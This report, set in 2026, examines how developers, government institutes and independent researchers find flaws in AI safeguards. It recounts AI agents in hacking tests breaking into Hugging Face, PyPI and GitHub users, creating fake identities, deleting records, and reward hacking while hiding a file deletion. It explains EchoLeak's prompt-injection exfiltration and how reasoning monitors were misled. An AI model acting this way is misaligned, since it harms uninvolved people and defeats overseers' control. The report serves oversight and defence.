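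An attacker without inside help would probably have found GPT-5.6 much harder to break. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to estimate what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 costing less than an estimated $14,000. UK AISI's better access may explain the different results, but the skill of its testers or the repairs OpenAI made before launch may also explain them.

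OpenAI's in-house team did better than outside testers with GPT-6 Astra, released that September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced working exploits. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it took steps to block them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met the criteria for their tests.

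OpenAI's own testers had an advantage because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The private teams were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. The two results may also reflect different standards. A private team's jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do something OpenAI prohibits and the model could still do the task well. OpenAI did not say whether the jailbreaks it found itself would have met that standard.

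SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's biological safeguards separately. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests they allowed fell by much less, from 99% to 95.3%.

The card's safeguards section describes no government testing. UK AISI or CAISI may still have tested the model, but readers cannot tell whether UK AISI, which repeatedly succeeded against GPT-5.6, would also have succeeded against a model that OpenAI considers much harder to jailbreak.

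On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software or services that the real target depends on. The system card, published less than four weeks earlier, had described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

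Both results can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary programming and worse in the situations UK AISI simulated. But someone who had read only the system card would probably have expected the opposite of what the institute found. That is a good reason to have evaluators who write their own tests, even when the developer has run a very large one.

### What the evidence leaves out

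The developers chose which of these findings to publish. Both companies used their 2025 posts to encourage more cooperation with government testers, so they had a reason to choose examples in which it had worked. The institutes depended on the companies for access and had little reason to challenge that account. The published record may therefore exaggerate how often government tests succeed, since tests that found nothing make uninteresting examples. It may also omit some of the most worrying results, because describing flaws that nobody could fix would be dangerous.

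No one has published how many flaws the in-house teams had already found in the same safeguards. A dozen reports from UK AISI would be a major contribution if OpenAI's staff had found five flaws, but a small one if they had found 500. The companies also did not publish how many of the reports described flaws they already knew about.

Some of the flaws were in prototypes, which developers expect to have problems. OpenAI and Anthropic might have found many of these flaws before release without help. They may also have searched less thoroughly because they knew a skilled government team was about to search too. The ChatGPT Agent case is more convincing because OpenAI had already released the product.

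Government testers received inside help, so their results should be read with some caution. OpenAI points out that UK AISI could find certain failures that would be much harder for a malicious user to discover. The results therefore exaggerate how easily a criminal could have broken the same safeguards, but not the testers' ability compared with OpenAI's own staff, who had at least as much information. Finding a flaw the developer missed takes more skill when the developer's testers had the same information than when they lacked it.

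### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would require a developer to give its own team and the government's the same version of a system, and to leave it unchanged while they searched. Both teams would need the same information, working hours and computing power. They would also have to agree in advance on which harms to look for, how to rate severity, and when two similar attacks count as one flaw. Each team would give its list of flaws to a third party before seeing the other's.

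The overlap between the two teams' lists would help estimate how many flaws both had missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose the developer's team found 40 flaws, the government's team found 15, and 10 were on both lists. The government's team would have found a quarter of the flaws on the developer's list. If it had also found about a quarter of all the flaws, there would be about 60 in total. The teams would have found 45 of them and missed about 15.

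If only two flaws appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 300 (40 × 15 ÷ 2), of which the teams together would have missed 247. The developer's longer list would then be much less reassuring. A small overlap would also be a strong reason to keep both teams, because each would be finding flaws the other missed.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If the developer gives the government's testers a list of known flaws, as Anthropic did, the testers will avoid those flaws. This makes the joint test more productive, but the overlap can no longer be used to estimate the total. The testers could begin without the list and receive it after handing in their first results.

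A third party could also plant flaws in a test system and count how many each team found. That would give a clear success rate for both teams, but only for the kinds of flaw it thought to plant.

The main drawback of a full comparison is that the developer could not repair the system during the search, which is hard to accept just before a launch. The developer could instead run the comparison on safeguards it was about to replace. It would also need to repeat the comparison on several systems, since one lucky discovery could decide the result on any single system.

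Developers could fill part of the gap with much less work. They already review each report they receive from a government team, so they could record whether the flaw was new, a variation on one they knew, or already on their list. They could then publish the three totals and the number of flaws still unrepaired, without describing any of the attacks. Readers would still depend on the developer's records, but the government's testers could check those records before publication.

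## Who noticed first when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Each had a practice task, such as breaking into a mock computer to retrieve hidden data, and some looked for a solution on other people's systems.

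These incidents happened in research tests where the testers had switched off the classifiers that block hacking, as is usual when measuring capability. The model behind most of the activity at OpenAI was a prototype that the company never meant to release. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how public products behave, though they are much more useful for judging how closely developers and governments watch their own tests.

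| Case | Who detected it, and how | How late | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, after a security alert on 19 July | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first break-in | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, by searching stored transcripts | Up to about three months | Its testing partner and the victims from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
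| Anthropic, one incident in January | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators | About seven months | The affected parties, then the public in September |
| UK AISI, 25–28 July | UK AISI, from a network alert | Up to three days | GitHub and other affected parties, the public on 4 August |

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

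On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network will respond. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Port sweeps are normal during a hacking test, which may be why they were not more worried, but it was not normal for agents that were supposed to work separately to share a message board.

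The agents' heavy use of the server brought it down late on 4 July. This time, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, blocked the route the agents had used, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again. The leaders overseeing the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, though other staff had seen it in May and June. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these signals.

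Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it before OpenAI made contact. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and Fortune (2026) quotes its description of "tens of thousands of automated actions". Platformer reports that Hugging Face used Chinese models to defend itself because it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models, whose hacking abilities the companies had limited on the US government's orders.

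OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of login credentials on the company's systems. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, in activity that was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

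Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker only by combining it. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI without help. But OpenAI's own discovery depended on the agents continuing to misbehave for almost a week after they had finished with Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, calling the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams.

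### Would the safeguards on public products have caught it?

OpenAI's technical report claims that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Part of the evidence is that its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. But ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a classifier that blocks dangerous hacking would probably flag honest attempts too, and would have stopped the attack by stopping the whole test.

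OpenAI's other experiments are more informative. When it gave agents the standing instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, their tendency to break into systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of the original level. Codex also has an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran this model on a set of transcripts from the incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls both results preliminary.

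OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Before July they covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. A monitor that only reports doesn't make a model less capable, so OpenAI could have used one without distorting the test results. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it improved them after studying this incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well they would have caught unfamiliar behavior.

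An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If this rule had existed in June and OpenAI had rated the 27 June alert as severe, the run would probably have stopped two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face.

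### Anthropic's stored transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. They had occurred in test environments built by Irregular, an outside firm. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

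In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and fifteen real systems ran the package. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

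Anthropic notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July, although at first it could not reach one of the victims. The other two had not noticed anything. PyPI's automated security checks had removed the malicious package after about an hour, which limited the damage. Nobody appears to have traced the package to Anthropic's model, so its removal did not alert the company.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek, the July search had missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is considerably more reassuring than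 the July search because it covered far more transcripts and found all the known cases.

The incidents took place over seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to raise an alarm. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one session ended only when the model had used up its text allowance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling can easily miss rare events. If a company reviewed a random 5% of its transcripts, it would have about a 30% chance of picking at least one of seven bad runs (1 − 0.95^7), and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

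It is still unclear whether Anthropic or Irregular overlooked an alert, as OpenAI did. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, lawmakers again asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, which Anthropic's reply to their first letter had not answered. They also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

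### Three days at UK AISI

UK AISI's test was much smaller. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total, and deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds (about 21%), compared with one of 35 for Sol (about 3%). These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

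In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. The maintainer refused. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent's reply to the maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it safely in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

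On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June. But the alert came from general network monitoring, and nobody was using a monitor designed to watch the test itself. UK AISI does not say when the maintainer refused, but people on GitHub probably became suspicious before UK AISI did, because the agent went on to edit its earlier messages to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

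UK AISI also missed warnings from outside. In May, METR had published a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. OpenAI's disclosure followed on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped its hacking tests two days later. UK AISI's agents took unapproved actions on the open internet from 25 July. The institute concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

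By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a hacking test. Over the next four days, the same model did so again in UK AISI's test. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the victims, but doesn't mention notifying UK AISI. It may have warned the institute privately. If it did not, this is one of the clearest examples of a developer knowing something that a government tester urgently needed. Whatever the law required either of them to report, a warning could have prevented an attack on an uninvolved GitHub user.

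### What gave the agents away

Every live alert that OpenAI and UK AISI have described came from ordinary security or systems monitoring, which detected a port sweep, a server failure, odd use of credentials and traffic through Tor. A company could have detected all of these 20 years ago, when the intruder would have been a person. Such monitoring works when an agent does something conspicuous, but it may miss one that sends its traffic in the usual way. In Anthropic's four cases, no alert is known to have reached anyone.

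Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a different weakness, which is that the reasoning can mislead them. Anthropic tested its new monitors of this kind on the transcripts of its first three incidents, and they missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The company's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. A tester would be unwise to rely on either kind alone.

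Outsiders could tell that something was wrong more easily than the testers could. Testers expect to see attacks during a hacking test, and the hard part is noticing that the target is real. To Hugging Face or a GitHub maintainer, an attack is suspicious from the start, even if they don't know that an AI is involved or which company is running it. But outsiders can't be relied on to notice, as Anthropic's two unsuspecting victims show. UK AISI admits that in several cases its agents came close to succeeding and only human vigilance stopped them.

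Testers could also have predicted which runs needed the most attention. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. In some of UK AISI's runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Checking beforehand that a task has a permitted solution takes little effort, but it would not have prevented every case, because some of UK AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had all the information they needed.

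UK AISI found its problem in three days, while Anthropic took months. This is weak evidence that governments are better at finding such problems, because UK AISI had 122 runs to watch and Anthropic had more than a thousand times as many. UK AISI's agent might also have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had not used Tor. Neither organization had set up a reliable way to detect in real time when an agent went beyond its task.

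Even a good monitor depends on the people who read its alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June.

### The investigations that followed

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because the models had generally written that they believed their targets were simulated. It revised that view in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.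 It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which the July post had not mentioned.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown how serious the problem was. They had never included a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no permitted solution. The flaw was in the model itself, and Anthropic found it only by investigating an accident.

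UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

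Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. This matters beyond hacking, because evaluators can easily explain away an awkward result by saying the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic's first explanation in July similarly relied on what its models had written.

Independent investigators have published less. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reported on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents the same day OpenAI released its own report. In September Anthropic signed an eight-week, extendable agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published findings on Anthropic's incidents by early December, so the public account of their causes still comes almost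 entirely from Anthropic.

All three organisations have changed how they run tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in every test where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI promised live monitoring, finer control over internet access, checks that tasks are solvable, and an audit of its past tests. By October, it had reported extensive work on isolation and monitoring (AISI, 2026), though its 1 October update acknowledged that some work remained. It has also released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts of a transcript to examine closely.

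Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, then resumed them with new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, try to break out of the test environment before using it, tell the model exactly what is off limits, and monitor each run live. These rules would have prevented or shortened most of these incidents. But a government evaluator may now have to meet a developer's security standards before testing that developer's model. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing the equivalent rules for companies that use Mythos 5 in their own work.

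## What do independent researchers find that neither side does?

Hugging Face's security team and a GitHub maintainer recognised the attacks of July 2026 although they had no part in the tests that led to them. Other outsiders look for flaws deliberately, often where developers and governments do not. Developers test their own models and products, while UK AISI and CAISI concentrate on a few severe harms, such as biological weapons and hacking. But other companies build the same models into products with different tools and access to different private data, and people use them in many languages. Developers and government evaluators might never find a flaw that appears only in a Swahili banking assistant.

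Most outsiders have only black-box access, so they are badly placed to find the subtler weaknesses that UK AISI found in classifiers. Their advantage is that there are many of them and they think differently. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best attacker on one public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

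In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case, largely from Aim Labs' account. The attacker only had to send the victim an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim did not have to click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read that email along with confidential documents and follow the instructions by putting secrets into the web address of an image. The victim's software then tried to load the image, which sent the secrets to the attacker.

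Microsoft had a defence at each stage. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed links to outside sites, and a rule limited where images could come from. Aim Labs got past all three. Like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, EchoLeak combined a prompt injection with weaknesses in ordinary software. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed the flaw, because the leak depended on how Copilot displayed an answer.

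Aim Labs reported EchoLeak privately to Microsoft that January. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Coordinated disclosure worked as intended, but customers were exposed for about four months without knowing it, and a criminal who found the flaw in that time could have used it until the fix. OpenAI had fixed the flaws CAISI found in one business day, though Microsoft may have had more of its product to change.

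EchoLeak is strong evidence for the value of outside researchers, because Microsoft had already released the product with defences against this type of attack. It also shows that existing arrangements for software can handle some AI flaws, since it received a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The response to the jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 went less smoothly, because the US government restricted the model before Anthropic had a fix. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it was much less independent of Anthropic than Aim Labs was of Microsoft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the episode gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show it had a credible way of receiving such reports, and the company has since opened a public channel for reporting jailbreaks that affect hacking.

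### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents for $171,800 in prizes. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, UK AISI and several other institutions, describes the results.

The contest covered 22 models from eight developers, including some not yet public, in 44 scenarios. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and contestants had to get it to buy a gun. Others involved leaking medical records or making forbidden payments. Contestants attacked either by talking to the agent or by hiding instructions in material it would read, without knowing which model they faced. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, which contestants could appeal to human experts at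 UK AISI.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour tested. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation. This difference is a good reason to worry about agents that read strangers' emails, even if the same model is hard to jailbreak in a chat.

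The researchers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attempt at each, depending on the model, and on nearly all behaviours with ten attempts for most models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models were especially likely to work on others. A flaw that an outsider finds in one company's model may therefore exist in its competitors' models too, and a developer that finds such a flaw in-house has little reason to tell its competitors.

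The total of 62,000 is much less informative about how many different flaws there were. Prizes depended partly on the number of successes, which rewarded contestants for reusing a trick. One template worked on 58% of behaviours for one Google model, with little more than the harmful request changed each time. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes the same problem in large collections of attacks, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A company that pays for thousands of attacks could therefore receive many copies of the same few.

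The tools in the contest were also simulated, so contestants could not have found a flaw like EchoLeak, which lay in the software of a real product. Gray Swan has since moved closer to real products. It ran further rounds with UK AISI and CAISI from late 2025 to August 2026, and then a three-week contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this contest tested hidden instructions against "production agent harnesses", the software in which working agents run.

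But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's November 2026 contest attracted 4,508 people, but only 1,179 (about 26%) broke any model. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. Its contests depend on a fairly small group of capable people, some of whom developers could hire.

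### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent meets a task's scoring criteria without properly doing the task. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

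An AI agent's tendency to cheat is sometimes merely annoying, but it can become a security flaw once the agent has the skill and the access. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Google's models varied so much that a customer would learn little about any one of them from the company's average. Still, Faisal reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

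Small differences between the best models mean less than they seem to, because each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A model that scored 62.8% must have cheated in at least 16 of them.

Neither developers nor governments publish many comparisons of different companies' models. A system card compares a company's new model mainly with its own earlier ones, and CAISI's public evaluations have concentrated on Chinese models. Outsiders cannot repeat Gray Swan's tests, because the company keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Gray Swan also earns money by testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. Google's poor results suggest that being a client does not guarantee a good score, but a client could still influence which tests Gray Swan writes.

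### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Unlike contest entrants, people who find a jailbreak at home often have no rules, judges or place to send their results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the main developers' arrangements for such findings in August 2026.

| Developer and subject | Who can report | Can the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only with OpenAI's consent |
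| Anthropic, the same weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone, but without payment | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Nobody, because any disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks | No agreed process |

The bug bounties in the first two rows let a company keep a flaw secret indefinitely, and they do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also decide how severe each reported flaw is, using criteria that participants cannot see.

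Google told users to report harmful answers inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could press a thumbs-down button but had no way to describe the method they had used to get the answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

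Both men have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper is describing how a company treated him. But most of their evidence is the companies' own published rules, which anyone can check.

A developer can have a legal reason to ignore reports of flaws. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk might later help someone prove that the company was negligent. A company with no channel for reporting jailbreaks has fewer such records, but it may also miss flaws it could have fixed.

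### Three proposals

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on the one for software. Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and send standard flaw reports, which would make flaws easier to reproduce and rank. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules (a safe harbour). Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

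The safe harbour is probably the easiest of these for a developer to offer, since it requires little beyond giving up lawsuits that the developer would rarely want to bring. The shared infrastructure is the hardest to build, but the 2025 contest strongly supports building it, because so many attacks worked on more than one company's systems. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, likewise calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

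CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It contacts all affected companies and publishes an advisory after they have had time to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also grade them on a common scale, pay researchers with money from the developers, and publish how long each company took to fix them. In July 2026, researchers at six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and developers do not have to respond to the reports.

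A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models at once, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. It could reduce that risk by deleting the exact prompts once every affected company had a copy.

### What carries over from software

The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre broadly welcomed public disclosure programmes in *From bugs to bypasses*, their September 2025 advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They expected the programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release and to give researchers practice.

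Much of the advice would be familiar to any software company. A developer should state clearly what counts as a success, deal with the weaknesses it can find on its own before inviting the public, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, notes that the principles draw partly on UK AISI's experience judging the Gray Swan contest. He also reports their warning that a company needs mature security management first, or it may mishandle the reports it receives.

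UK AISI and the centre were less sure what should happen after a report arrives. With ordinary software, an engineer can usually say which versions contain a bug and whether a patch removes it. The two bodies left open how developers should repair a weak safeguard, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. The last problem is serious because a prompt injection that makes a chatbot rude could make the same model send a payment if the model has access to a bank account. A researcher who tests only the chatbot cannot know whether the model has that access elsewhere, and the model's developer may not know either.

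### Objections and replies

Public programmes can attract more reports than one person could reasonably read. Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 produced 157,308 successful attacks in 12 days. At five minutes each, one reviewer would need about seven years of full-time work to check them. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre also warned that sorting reports could be a considerable burden.

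Most of the sorting can arguably be automated. In the 2025 contest an automated judge made the first decision, and the researchers used text similarity to group attacks that followed the same template. A programme can also reject reports that its software cannot reproduce. This would work well for jailbreaks with a clear definition of success, but less well for a complicated flaw like EchoLeak, whose importance may not be obvious. CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were harmless, and an automatic filter might have rejected the report.

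Another objection is that publishing flaws helps attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models. They would keep working prompts and the harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. Aim Labs waited for Microsoft's repair before publishing, and the organisers of the 2025 contest planned to keep their leaderboard private, partly to prevent misuse.

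Permanent secrecy also has risks. Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it instead. Other researchers may publish out of frustration. Delaying publication by a few months removes most of the danger for a model that runs on its developer's servers. It helps much less with open-weight models, where a responsible researcher may never be able to publish more than a description without the prompts.

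The most fundamental objection is that some AI flaws have no patch. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme partly for this reason, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. CSET's *Securing AI* partly supports this view, as it expects fixes to be slow and imperfect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

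Both sides are partly right. Some individual jailbreaks can be fixed, as Anthropic showed by repairing the one that had taken Fable 5 offline, but there is no fix so far for prompt injection as a whole. Microsoft still stopped EchoLeak without making Copilot immune to hidden instructions. According to Reddy and Gujral, its changes included removing certain links and images from outside material, which closed the route the stolen data had taken. When a developer has no fix, customers who know about the flaw can still protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting an agent from their email.

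### What legal protection researchers have

Independent researchers have much less protection than government testers, who work with the developer's agreement. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks most developers' usage rules, so a researcher can lose an account. Many software companies offer a safe harbour to people who report vulnerabilities, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it may not apply to jailbreaks, because the same companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes it covers.

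Independent researchers face somewhat less risk of prosecution in the United States than they once did. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law. The department could withdraw that policy, and companies can still sue. The policy also defines such research as work on security flaws. Finding EchoLeak would easily qualify, but it is less clear whether getting a chatbot to explain a chemical weapon would.

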